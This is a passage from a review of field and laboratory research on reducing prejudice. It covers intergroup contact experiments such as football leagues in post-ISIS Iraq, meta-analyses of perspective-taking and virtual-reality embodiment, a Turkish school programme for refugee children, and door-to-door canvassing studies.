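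Perhaps close contact teaches people something fairly specific, such as that a roommate from a minority does his share of the work, and broader opinions about immigration depend on many other things. Enjoyment may also matter. Lowe contrasts a youth camp in India that improved relations between Hindus and Muslims with a vocational course in Afghanistan, where locals spent over 300 hours with migrants but did not change their attitudes or behaviour toward them. He wonders whether the camp worked better because it was more fun, but nobody seems to have tested this.

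### Football after ISIS

In the cricket league and the factory, the clearest changes concerned people the participants had met or worked with. An effect generalises when it spreads from those people to their whole group, or to other groups. A few new friendships are worth something, but most programmes are meant to change how people treat strangers.

The best-known test took place in northern Iraq. The Islamic State (ISIS) captured Mosul in June 2014, and about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan. Many of them believe their Muslim neighbours were complicit. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes an experiment that recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams for two-month leagues. Mousa added three players to each team. In randomly chosen teams the newcomers were Muslims who had also fled ISIS, and in the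 others they were Christians of similar ability. Teammates had to cooperate to win, league rules gave newcomers roughly equal playing time, and local Christian leaders endorsed the leagues.

Mousa measured three behaviours toward Muslims in or around the leagues. Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely than those on all-Christian teams to vote for a Muslim to receive a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team the next season. Six months after the leagues ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week.

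The 49-point difference partly reflects who was already on the team. A man on a mixed team could train with Muslims by turning up to practice, while a man on an all-Christian team had to find Muslims elsewhere. Mousa points out that 15% of the mixed teams recruited more Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood, so habit isn't the whole explanation. It is still an achievement for a mixed team to stay together for six months in a region where the two communities largely live apart. The vote for the prize is better evidence that goodwill spread beyond the team, because players could not vote for a teammate.

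Mousa also measured what the men did away from football. She invited them to a mixed social evening with dinner and traditional dancing, and encouraged them to bring their families. She gave each of them an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a Muslim-majority city about 40 minutes away by car. She also let them donate their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organisation or to one that helped both communities. She found no detectable difference on any of these measures between men from mixed teams and men from all-Christian teams. Men from mixed teams also didn't report feeling more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or blaming Muslim civilians less for the suffering of Christians.

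A small positive effect can go undetected, so Mousa compared the two sets of behaviours directly. Having Muslim teammates raised the chance of tolerant behaviour by about 30 percentage points more in the football setting than outside it. She had not planned this analysis in advance, but imprecise measurement alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The meaning of this gap is less certain, because the behaviours differ in more than whom they concern. Driving to Mosul takes petrol, time and perhaps some courage, unlike voting for a prize, so men who felt much warmer toward Muslims in general might still have stayed at home. The comparison is also complicated because the men on all-Christian teams played in leagues that included Muslims. When Mousa compared men on mixed teams with men in a separate league that had no Muslims, she found that those on mixed teams did behave more tolerantly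 off the field. She had not assigned that league at random, so this is only a hint that the main comparison understates the effect.

Men whose mixed teams reached the final behaved better toward Muslim strangers, while success alone had little effect. This may mean that it takes an exceptionally good experience to outweigh a war. But successful teams might have had unusual players from the start, and Mousa presents the finding as one for future research to test.

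### How much weaker is the effect on the whole group?

Lowe looked for the same pattern across his preregistered experiments. He compared outcomes that concerned the outgroup in general, such as warmth toward immigrants, with outcomes that could include the people met, such as a person's number of outgroup friends. The effects on the outgroup in general were 0.14 to 0.2σ smaller, a large gap compared with the average effect of 0.08σ. Of the outcomes in that average, 85% concerned the outgroup in general.

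In his own cricket league, men with teammates from other castes also traded and made friends with other-caste players from outside their team. These effects were weaker than those on team selection. They show goodwill spreading within a village, where most people probably know each other at least by sight, but not to other castes in general.

Clochard's review finds a difference in the same direction, but a much smaller one. Of his 209 outcomes, 29 concern the specific people met, and the average effect on these is only slightly larger than the average effect on outcomes about the whole outgroup, which is also clearly positive. However, he pools outcomes from many papers, and those that measure outcomes about the people met may differ from the rest in other ways. Lowe's comparison is fairer because it uses outcomes from the same experiment, but only six experiments of contact alone and six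 of whole programmes measured both kinds. It's fairly safe to say that the effect weakens as it spreads beyond the people met, but the estimated size of the drop could easily change as more experiments measure it.

Pettigrew and Tropp reached a more optimistic conclusion in their 2006 review. As Lowe summarises it, they found similar effects on attitudes toward the people met, toward the outgroup as a whole, and even toward groups that had no part in the contact. But we would expect the same pattern if tolerant people seek contact, because someone who is open to strangers in general will probably like the outgroup members they know, the group itself, and other groups too. Most of the studies in the review were surveys, so the similar correlations can't show that goodwill spread from the people met to their group or to other groups.

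Lowe recommends a better way to measure how far goodwill spreads, based on an experiment with Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria. Participants played a dictator game, deciding how much of a sum of money to give another player, who was sometimes a classmate from the programme and sometimes a stranger. Because the decision was the same each time, the results couldn't be explained by one choice requiring more of participants than another, as they might be with the restaurant voucher. Researchers could extend the method by making the other player someone from the same village, then someone from another part of the country, to see where the generosity stops.

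### How much should one person change your mind?

Some of the weakening is perfectly reasonable. One good experience with one person is weak evidence about millions of others. A standard model of learning makes this more precise. Suppose that someone is unsure how trustworthy a group is on average, and also knows that its members differ from each other. After the person meets n members, their estimate of the group's average should change by

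change = [n × u² / (n × u² + v²)] × s

where u is how unsure the person is about the group's average, v is how much they think its members differ, and s is how much better the members they met turned out to be than expected. Both u and v are standard deviations.

In an invented example on a scale from 0 to 100, a man expects members of an outgroup to score 40 on average, with u = 5 and v = 20, and then gets to know one who deserves an 80. His opinion of that person rises by 40 points, but his estimate of the group should rise by only 25/425 of that, or about 2 points. If he instead meets ten members who average 80, his estimate of the group should rise by 250/650 of 40, or about 15 points.

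This model helps explain the results of an experiment by Chakraborty, Lowe and colleagues (2024), which Lowe describes in his review. They randomly assigned some Hindus one Muslim workmate for all six days and others a new one each day. Working with one person was better for building social and economic ties. Only those who met several people changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither arrangement changed how Hindus behaved toward Muslims as a group. Programmes that introduce each participant to a single outgroup member, as half of those in Lowe's review did, may therefore be better suited to making friends than to changing opinions of a group.

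People don't always learn as they should under the model. Someone who thinks members of an outgroup are all alike will set v too low and read too much into one encounter. The most useful lesson of contact for them could be that the group's members vary, which would make them generalise less. Others may learn nothing about the group because they treat the person they met as an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. A man can like his Muslim teammate but decide that the teammate is "not like the others", and so keep the same opinion of other Muslims.

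### Typical members and visible groups

The usual remedies for subtyping are to introduce people who seem typical of their group and to keep their group membership noticeable. Lowe traces the idea to the psychologists Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown, who argued in 1986 that contact generalises best when people can connect what they see in a person to that person's group. In the model's terms, people learn about a group from an encounter only if they see the person they met as representative of it.

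In a study outside the laboratory, Alrababa'h and colleagues (2021) prompted British football fans to think of Mohamed Salah, a star footballer who is Muslim, as typical of Muslims. Lowe reports that the results favoured the idea that goodwill spreads more easily when a person is seen as typical of their group. But the fans knew Salah as a celebrity and didn't meet him, so the same prompt might not help people who share a team or an office.

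Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller gave nearly the opposite advice in 1984. They argued that contact works best when people stop thinking about groups and get to know each other as individuals, because this weakens their habit of sorting people into categories. Another proposal is that people should focus on a larger group that includes both sides. The jogger experiment suggests that this can work within limits, since a shared identity as football fans still left out the man in the plain shirt.

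It may be possible to combine these approaches, for instance by letting people become comfortable with each other as individuals before bringing up their groups. That order would make sense if anxiety has to fall first, as Pettigrew and Tropp suspect. But visible group membership also carries a risk, because if good experiences generalise more easily when people see each other as representatives of their groups, bad experiences probably do too.

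Psychologists have tested typicality and visibility in laboratory experiments, but field experiments often avoid drawing attention to groups. Lowe avoided it in his cricket league so that players wouldn't guess the purpose of the study and answer accordingly. This makes the results more trustworthy but may have made generalisation less likely. He suggests that future field experiments deliberately vary both features. One natural setting would be a simulation like Model United Nations, where students represent their countries while working together on a problem.

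### Spread to friends, families and other groups

Goodwill might also reach people who have had no contact themselves. In one version of this, which psychologists call the extended contact effect, just knowing that someone from your own group has a close friend in the outgroup improves your attitudes towards the outgroup. The Nigerian programme for farmers and herders may have worked partly in this way, since it improved attitudes among people who had mostly not taken part. However, when Mousa and colleagues ran a 12-week support programme for Lebanese and Syrian adolescents, they found mostly no effect on the participants' parents. As Lowe says, children may influence other children more than they influence their parents.

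In the secondary transfer effect, contact with one group improves attitudes toward other groups not involved in the contact. If the effect were strong, contact would be far more valuable, because a school could reduce prejudice against several minorities by mixing pupils from just two groups. The main support for it here is the 2006 review by Pettigrew and Tropp, but general tolerance could explain that result even if the contact changed nothing. In the experiments, goodwill also seems to weaken noticeably between a teammate and other members of the teammate's group, so it would be odd if it reached unrelated groups at full strength.

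One result from the football leagues suggests how some goodwill could spread beyond teammates. Christians on mixed teams scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on an index of national unity, mostly because they agreed more that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary. Someone who comes to believe this has a reason to be fairer to every group in the country. Yet the same men were no more comfortable with Muslims as neighbours, even though the questions covered the Shi'ite Shabak and Sunni Arab communities their new teammates came from. Mousa notes that the index mostly measures abstract attitudes, and people may accept a principle long before they apply it to new neighbours.

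A fair test of secondary transfer would randomly assign contact with one group and then measure behaviour toward another. It would also need a comparison group that did the same activity without the contact. In the cricket league, men on teams made up entirely of their own caste sent more money in a trust game than men who didn't play, whatever their partner's caste. Sending money in this game pays off only if the partner returns some of it, so sending more suggests more trust. If Lowe had compared mixed teams only with men who didn't play, he could have mistaken the benefits of playing cricket for the benefits of meeting other castes.

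## Does imagining another person's point of view increase concern for them?

Perspective-taking is easier to organise than intergroup contact, which requires someone to recruit participants, arrange a venue and persuade both groups to turn up. It needs only one person and an instruction to imagine someone else's point of view. Psychologists have used such instructions since the late 1960s to produce empathic concern in the laboratory.

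In a typical experiment, participants receive one of three instructions and then learn about someone in trouble. McAuliffe and colleagues take their examples from an experiment by Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997), in which participants listened to a broadcast interview:

- Imagine-other: try to imagine how the person in the interview feels about what happened and how it has affected their life.
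- Imagine-self: try to imagine how you would feel if it had happened to you, and how it would affect your life.
- Remain-objective: stay detached, and don't get caught up in what the person has been through or how they feel.

Participants who followed either "imagine" instruction reported more concern than those who tried to remain objective. But Buonaiuto (2024) explains in *Do You See What I See?* that the imagine-self participants became distressed for themselves and gave priority to relieving that distress, while the imagine-other participants mainly wanted to help the person they had heard. Someone who wants to feel less upset can help, but can also stop listening.

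Batson and other colleagues published a second paper that year on whether feeling for one member of a stigmatised group improves feelings toward the group. In its three experiments, imagine-other participants reported between 0.98σ and 1.23σ more concern than remain-objective participants. These effects are very large, although the groups being compared had only 22 to 48 people each. Results like these helped make the instructions a standard tool.

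Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000) used a different task, in which participants looked at a photograph of someone and wrote about a day in that person's life. The perspective-takers wrote as if they were the person. The best-known explanation for the benefits of this exercise is that people's ideas of themselves and of the other person come to overlap. Perspective-takers start to see some of their own traits in the person, and since most people think fairly well of themselves, they come to think better of the person too. Some of this goodwill may then extend to the person's group. To measure overlap, researchers often show participants pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees and ask which pair best represents their relationship with the other person.

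### Compared with what?

When an experiment compares imagine-other with remain-objective instructions, a difference in concern between the groups doesn't show that imagining the other person increased it. The first instruction might have raised concern, the second might have lowered it, or both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a control group that receives no instruction or an irrelevant one.

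McAuliffe and colleagues collected 177 effects from 85 papers, all measuring adults' self-reported concern for a person whom the researchers presented as real. They pooled each kind of comparison separately:

| Comparison | Effects pooled | Difference in concern | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other against remain-objective | 107 | 0.68σ | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagine-self against remain-objective | 17 | 0.56σ | 0.37 to 0.75 |
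| No instruction against remain-objective | 13 | 0.45σ | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine-other against imagine-self | 19 | 0.12σ | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Imagine-other against no instruction | 18 | 0.08σ | −0.02 to 0.17 |

People who tried to imagine the other person's feelings felt only slightly more concern (0.08 standard deviations) than people who received no instruction, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who tried to remain objective felt 0.45 standard deviations less concern than those who received no instruction. So when the imagining group is compared with the objective group, about 85% of the apparent gain from perspective-taking (0.45 of 0.53 standard deviations) comes from people in the objective group holding their concern down.

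The direct estimate of 0.68σ is higher than 0.53σ, probably because of publication bias. Of the 107 effects behind the direct estimate, 84% were statistically significant, although the median study had only about a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. McAuliffe and colleagues tried eight ways of correcting for bias, which gave estimates from 0.05σ to 0.67σ. They distrust the lowest figure because it comes from a method that tends to overcorrect. The other two comparisons in the calculation varied much less across the methods. The advantage of imagine-other over no instruction stayed between 0.03σ and 0.10σ, and the effect of remaining objective stayed between 0.36σ and 0.53σ.

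A preregistered experiment that McAuliffe ran with other colleagues in 2018 had similar results, with more than 150 people in each group. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants given no instruction reported an average concern of 5.67, while those who tried to remain objective reported 5.07, a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. Participants who imagined the other person's feelings reported 0.19 standard deviations more concern than the no-instruction group, and those who imagined themselves in the person's place reported 0.06 more.

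Perspective-taking probably still contributes to concern, because people feel less concern when they try to stop doing it. They may do it automatically, or out of a habit that takes some effort. Either way, telling people to take another's perspective is not much use, because they are already doing so.

This conclusion applies to people who are already paying attention. Participants in an experiment have to listen to the interview, whereas in ordinary life people often avoid stories they expect to upset them or cost them money. An appeal that got them to listen might raise concern by more than 0.08σ, even if most of the increase came from listening rather than from imagining the other person's point of view. Some experiments also find that imagine-other instructions help mainly people who are usually less agreeable or less concerned about others. Participants also have little reason to try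 hard. Longer training in compassion has raised concern and helping in several studies, but the benefit may disappear when the comparison group does another absorbing activity. Participants may therefore partly be giving the answers they think the researchers want.

The biggest weakness of this evidence about the empathy gap is that only 41 of the 177 effects concerned someone the researchers clearly presented as an outgroup member. McAuliffe and colleagues thought perspective-taking might help more in these cases, where concern usually starts lower. But in the comparison with no instruction, the effect was 0.36σ lower for outgroup members, enough to turn the small average benefit into a loss. They think this was a false positive, because it didn't appear in the much larger comparison with instructions to remain objective and was no longer significant when they defined outgroups more broadly.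 That seems reasonable, but it leaves very little evidence that telling people to imagine an outsider's feelings raises concern above its ordinary level.

### Exercises about other groups

Buonaiuto's doctoral thesis covers outgroups more fully, but concern less so. She pooled 147 experiments with 21,841 people that compared perspective-taking about an outgroup with a control condition. The experiments measured attitudes and behaviour toward the outgroup, and felt closeness to it, including overlap between self and other.

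Perspective-taking improved attitudes by 0.19 standard deviations on average, or about 4 points on the feeling thermometer, and increased felt closeness by 0.31 standard deviations. Its effect on behaviour was 0.09 standard deviations and not statistically significant. However, only 18 comparisons measured behaviour, and the estimate was too imprecise to show that behaviour changes less than attitudes do.

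The type of exercise seemed to matter a good deal. These are the effects on attitudes and behaviour combined:

| Exercise | Comparisons | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine yourself as an outgroup member | 49 | 0.07σ | No (p = 0.124) |
| Imagine how one outgroup member feels | 99 | 0.24σ | Yes |
| Imagine how the outgroup feels | 16 | 0.39σ | Yes |
| Write, for example about a day in someone's life | 55 | 0.34σ | Yes |
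| Read a narrative | 41 | 0.22σ | Yes |
| Watch a video | 21 | 0.20σ | Yes |
| Use an avatar, in a game or virtual reality | 13 | −0.01σ | No |
| Imagine only, with no other task | 5 | −0.02σ | No |

Imagining another person's feelings worked better than imagining oneself in their place, which fits the idea that imagine-self instructions draw attention to one's own distress. However, the effects of the instruction and the medium are hard to separate. Galinsky and Moskowitz told participants to write as if they were the person in the photograph, which Buonaiuto uses as her example of an imagine-self instruction. This classic task therefore combines the weakest kind of instruction with the most effective medium. The low average for imagine-self may also partly reflect the avatar studies, since controlling an outgroup member's avatar is, in effect, imagining oneself as that person.

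Writing may help because it takes time and makes people come up with details. It could also make participants feel they should be consistent, since it would be awkward to write a sympathetic page about someone and then give a hostile answer about their group. Simply imagining another person's point of view had no detectable effect, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only five comparisons.

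There are several reasons to treat 0.19σ as an upper estimate. Buonaiuto required studies to have a control group but didn't restrict what that group did. If some control participants were trying to remain objective, part of the effect could again come from the comparison group. She found evidence of publication bias, although more than a quarter of the studies came from dissertations, which should reduce the problem. Only about 7% of the studies collected follow-up data, and about three-quarters used student samples. The results also varied much more than chance would produce, and in some experiments perspective-taking made people more hostile, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular exercise.

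### Wearing another body

Virtual reality can give people a body that looks like an outgroup member's. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* defines embodiment as full control of an avatar whose movements match the user's own. The matching movements create the illusion that the avatar's body belongs to the user. If overlap between self and other reduces prejudice, embodiment may be the most direct way to create that overlap.

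The early results were encouraging. *I can see my virtual body in a mirror* describes an experiment in which 12 minutes in a Black virtual body reduced white participants' implicit preference for white people. In another experiment, participants copied the movements of a virtual Tai Chi teacher, and the benefit of having a Black virtual body lasted at least a week. Researchers usually infer implicit preferences from how quickly people pair each group with pleasant or unpleasant words in a timed sorting task. A change in this measure doesn't necessarily mean a change in concern or in how people treat others.

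Buonaiuto's average of roughly zero for avatars is therefore surprising, especially since avatars raised felt closeness by 0.43 standard deviations. She suggests that the experience may be too confronting. Many of these exercises put people through discrimination or violence, and someone who has just been the target of a racist attack in virtual reality may feel closer to the victims but also want to avoid the subject.

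Another of her explanations is that participants in an imagine-self exercise may feel close to the outgroup member because they are imagining themselves in that person's body. Liking themselves in another body need not make them like other people who look similar. If so, more overlap between self and other won't always mean less prejudice toward the group. The pattern she is explaining may also not be real, because only three comparisons measured the effect of avatars on closeness.

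Newer evidence is more favourable to virtual reality. *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025) pooled 85 studies with 11,746 people who used headsets to experience something about a vulnerable outgroup. The average effects were 0.48σ for empathy, 0.38σ for attitudes, 0.27σ for closeness and 0.14σ for behaviour. Closeness changed less than attitudes did, the opposite of what Buonaiuto found.

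The two reviews cover rather different material. About half of the productions in the 2025 review were 360-degree videos, many of which let viewers watch refugees and other people in their own surroundings without taking on anyone else's body. Canet and Marin-Garcia used only published articles and only outcomes measured straight after the experience. Buonaiuto included dissertations but excluded an experiment in which people had a Black or white avatar and only described pictures of everyday scenes, because nothing in it invited them to consider an outgroup member's experience.

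That last difference may be important. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment*, participants had an outgroup avatar in a neutral setting, and their implicit racial bias fell. Two earlier studies that used unpleasant or stressful scenes found that bias rose. So having an outgroup avatar may reduce bias when nothing bad happens to the avatar, which would fit Buonaiuto's suspicion about confronting scenes. If so, designers who put people through an outgroup's worst experiences could be undermining the effect they want.

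It is still unclear whether virtual reality works much better than simply imagining another person's perspective. In eight studies from the 2025 review, perspective-taking in virtual reality had an average advantage of 0.31σ over traditional methods such as imagining or reading, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average effect of 0.29σ in the nine studies that recruited the general public instead of students was not significant either. Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe pooled 39 studies in *Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality* and found that virtual reality changed attitudes more than less immersive media did, but that embodiment made no difference. Their review is one of the six that Canet and Marin-Garcia built on, so the two papers don't provide independent support. If embodiment makes no difference, the benefits of virtual reality probably have more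 to do with attention or vividness than with seeming to have another person's body.

### A school year of practice

Most of these exercises last minutes. Turkish primary schools tried a much longer one after large numbers of Syrian refugee children joined their classes. Alan, Baysan and colleagues (2021), in *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools*, ran a preregistered experiment in 80 schools with more than 6,500 children aged 8 to 12, about 16% of them refugees. Despite about two years of contact at school before the experiment, refugees had fewer friends in class and reported bullying more often.

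In 40 randomly chosen schools, teachers received training and a book of activities called *Understanding Each Other*. From November 2018 to May 2019, they were supposed to spend three lessons a week on it. In one activity, children guessed what a classmate was feeling, first happiness and anger, then subtler emotions. In another, they watched a cartoon about someone being left out and filled in the characters' thought bubbles. They also read diary entries by a child who had just arrived at a new school and by another writing about a new friend from abroad. The materials never explicitly mentioned ethnicity.

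Children in the other 40 schools spent the same number of hours on projects about hygiene or the environment, or on art and games. Because children in both groups of schools spent equal time together, extra contact cannot be the explanation.

To measure violence, the researchers asked an administrator in each school, who had no previous knowledge of the programme, to record serious incidents over ten school days. In the comparison schools, children from the classes in the study started an average of 1.88 incidents. In the programme schools, they started 1.21 fewer, a fall of 64%. Incidents with a victim from these classes fell by half, so the lessons did not make children easier targets.

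However, children's own reports of bullying did not improve overall, and neither did teachers' ratings of behaviour. Alan and colleagues had anticipated that this might happen, because lessons about other people's feelings could make children and teachers quicker to notice unkindness. The programme may also have prevented serious fights without reducing everyday insults much. The administrators' records cover only two weeks, so the case for the programme shouldn't rest on the 64% figure alone.

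Refugee children in the programme schools were also about 25% more likely to have a Turkish classmate who helped them when they were sad, and 21% more likely to have one who helped with homework. Ethnic segregation in classroom friendships fell by about 15%, although this estimate was only marginally significant. Refugee children scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on a test of Turkish, even though the programme had no academic content.

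The children also played games for tokens they could exchange for small gifts. In a trust game like the one in the cricket league, children from the programme sent 19% more tokens to classmates and 14% more to strangers at other schools. In a dictator game, the children could give tokens to a child at a school the researchers had not visited. The programme raised the share who gave something by 7 percentage points when the instructions didn't mention the recipient's background, and by 10 points when they described the recipient as a Syrian refugee.

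That last result comes closest in this experiment to directly testing the empathy gap. For the Turkish children, the refugee recipient was an outgroup member they had never met, and the extra generosity was greater toward refugees than toward a child of unstated background. The donors also gave up something that nobody could repay. But they included refugee children, so the result isn't a pure measure of how Turkish children changed.

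The reason the programme worked is less clear. Alan and colleagues looked for changes in empathic concern, ethnic bias, impulsiveness and emotional intelligence, but the clearest change was that children reported making more effort to see things from other people's perspectives. After months of lessons on doing this, they knew which answers sounded good, so their reports may overstate the change. The curriculum also included stories, videos, games and special training for teachers. The researchers describe it as a mixture of imagining others' views, hearing about their experiences and sharing one's own, so the results can't isolate the effect of imagining.

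Teachers estimated that they had covered about 60% of the material on average, and about 16% had covered none, mainly because the ministry had moved them to other schools. The results include all of these classes, so the programme might work better if taught in full. All the teachers, in both sets of schools, had volunteered, so the programme might be less effective with less willing teachers.

According to J-PAL, a research network that helped to fund the study, the programme cost US$5.40 per child. It was cheap because it used existing teachers and school hours already set aside for projects. An adapted version in Bogotá, Colombia, now reaches about 8,000 local and migrant children in 121 schools, and researchers are studying its effects. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teaching Students Perspective-taking to Mitigate Social Exclusion of Refugee Children in Turkey* describes a follow-up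 of the original children in middle school, where they have new classmates. This will be a hard test of whether the children learned to treat people differently or were only kinder within their original class.

### From one person to a whole group

Brief exercises less readily change how people feel about anyone other than the person they imagine. *Reducing automatic intergroup bias through perspective taking?* (2023) reports two studies in which participants took the perspective of an outgroup member. They came to like that person more and see them as more similar to themselves, and their automatic reactions to the person also changed. But these effects did not extend to the person's ethnic group as a whole.

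Contact often has the same limitation, as it did in the Iraqi football leagues. People should learn even less about a group from an imagined encounter than from a real one, because they supply much of the content themselves and may get it wrong. The Turkish pupils practised imagining the perspectives of many classmates and characters over most of a school year, which may be why their generosity extended to children they had never met.

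A simpler approach might be to imagine the group from the start. In Buonaiuto's review, exercises about a whole group had a larger average effect than exercises about one member (0.39σ against 0.24σ), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Barth and Stürmer (2016) compared the two approaches directly. They asked some participants to imagine how a 17-year-old Herero called Katundu had experienced historical events in Namibia, and others to imagine how the Herero as a group had experienced them. In their first study, those who imagined the group's experience supported reconciliation measures more. In the next two studies, the two exercises worked about equally well.

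## Does listening to people work better than imagining their view?

Someone who imagines another person's point of view may feel more warmly toward that person and still be wrong about what the person thinks. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that tested whether imagining another person's view makes people more accurate. The researchers first described some of the tests to 336 people, and about 68% predicted that participants who imagined the other person's view would do better than participants who got no advice.

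### Guessing and asking

In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers by naming the emotion in a face or posture, trying to tell genuine smiles from fake ones, or deciding whether someone in a video was lying. In most of the next nine, they predicted how a romantic partner or a stranger they had just talked to would answer questions, such as how much that person would enjoy bowling or how funny they would find a joke. The researchers then compared the predictions with the person's real answers.

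Eyal and colleagues needed people's real answers because someone can become less self-centred without becoming more accurate. People tend to assume that others share their opinions. If a researcher asks Democrats to predict Republicans' views only on issues where the parties disagree, anyone who relies less on their own opinion will score better, even if they understand Republicans no better than before. Married couples tend to agree, so a husband who relies less on his own opinion may predict his wife's less accurately. Eyal and colleagues therefore avoided questions on which they already knew the two people would differ.

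A separate test of self-centredness used a story about a girl whose sister moves her violin while she is out. Participants who took the girl's perspective were less inclined to expect her to look in the new place, which only they and the sister knew about. But on the accuracy tests, being told to take the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23σ on average (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). Most of the individual comparisons showed no significant difference, so concluding that the instruction doesn't help is safer than concluding that it does harm. Participants did seem to follow it. In the first fifteen experiments, they reported trying harder to adopt the other person's view and took longer to answer.

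The last experiment added a more obvious method, which Eyal and colleagues call perspective-getting: learning another person's view by asking, listening or reading their own account. The researchers recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted how much the other would agree with each of 20 statements of taste and opinion, on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. A comparison group used any strategy they liked.

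| Method | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Those who imagined their partner's day got the fewest answers right and overestimated their scores the most. But the evidence that imagining makes people overconfident is mixed. In the experiments with strangers' faces and videos, it made people slightly less confident, and in the next nine experiments it made no clear difference. Oddly, people who had asked about every statement rated their confidence no higher than anyone else did, although their partners had more or less given them the answers.

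Imagining another person's view probably fails because it adds no new information. People who set aside their own opinion have to replace it with something they already believe, such as a stereotype or an old impression, which may be no more accurate. The comparison group also had to think about the other person's mind to answer. As with empathic concern, the instruction may mostly tell people to do what they are already doing.

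Asking has limits too. Partners who discussed half the statements did well on those, but no better than the comparison group on the rest. But Eyal and colleagues used largely unrelated statements, and in ordinary life one answer would probably reveal more about the next. People can also lie or misunderstand themselves. These experiments mostly involved couples and strangers, so they don't show how well people imagine the views of an outgroup they dislike. People would probably do worse at that, because they usually know less about the group.

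### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Political canvassers have tried to change voters' attitudes by going door to door and exchanging stories with them. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested conversations in Miami about transgender people, soon after the county had banned discrimination against them.

The canvasser knocked unannounced, asked for a particular voter, and explained that there might be a vote on repealing the law. The voter gave an opinion and watched a video with arguments from both sides. The canvasser defined "transgender" and, if transgender, said so. Then the canvasser asked the voter about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with what transgender people go through. Broockman and Kalla call this analogic perspective-taking. Finally, the canvasser asked whether the conversation had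 changed the voter's mind, and how. The visit took about ten minutes.

An earlier article in *Science*, by LaCour and Green, reported on similar conversations about same-sex marriage. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people?* (2016) recounts that Broockman and Kalla helped uncover fraud in that study and that the journal retracted it. Their own experiment began with an online survey that did not mention canvassing. They randomly assigned 1,825 people who completed it to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of them at their doors, and 385 to 429 answered each of four follow-up surveys.

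The conversations raised voters' ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on the feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference in acceptance lasted at least three months and appeared whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

Support for the anti-discrimination law was no higher at first. After six weeks, the researchers began defining "transgender" in the survey question, and a gap of 0.36 points appeared on a seven-point scale. They then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained. Elizabeth Paluck, who led the review of 418 prejudice experiments, called this test ingenious, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. But the gaps after the advertisement and at three months were significant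 only on one-sided tests, so the evidence on the law is weaker than the evidence on acceptance.

### Stories compared with arguments

The Miami experiment couldn't show which part of the conversation worked. Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) therefore compared versions of the conversation in three preregistered experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States.

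The first concerned unauthorised immigrants and ran before the 2018 elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. In the full version, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. They showed interest in the voter's views and didn't criticise hostile remarks, but they also corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. A shorter version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the stories.

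Kalla and Broockman expected stories to work better because people often defend their existing opinions to protect their self-image. A voter who hears an argument is being told they are wrong, and they can look for a counterargument. A story is harder to dispute, and people can more easily reconsider an opinion when nobody is condemning it.

The second and third experiments concerned transgender people. In the second, some canvassers exchanged personal stories and also showed a video of a transgender woman. She described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet until other customers stepped in. Other canvassers only showed and discussed the video. In the third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories by phone. The table compares each version with a short conversation on an unrelated subject, averaged over all the follow-up surveys:

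| Conversation | Reduction in prejudice | Rise in support for inclusive policies | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants: stories and arguments | 0.07σ | 0.09σ | 3 to 6 months |
| Immigrants: arguments only | about 0 | about 0 | 3 to 6 months |
| Transgender people: personal stories and video | 0.08σ | 0.07σ | 1 month |
| Transgender people: video only | 0.09σ | 0.07σ | 1 month |
| Transgender people: personal stories by phone | 0.05σ | 0.03σ | 1 month |

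The first experiment is good evidence that stories matter. The full version had significantly larger effects than the arguments alone. This difference is hard to explain by voters guessing what the researchers wanted, since both versions made the canvasser's position clear. However, the full conversations averaged 11 minutes and the arguments-only ones 5, so extra time and attention may explain part of the difference. Simply meeting an immigrant can't be the main explanation, because canvassers who weren't immigrants were also effective.

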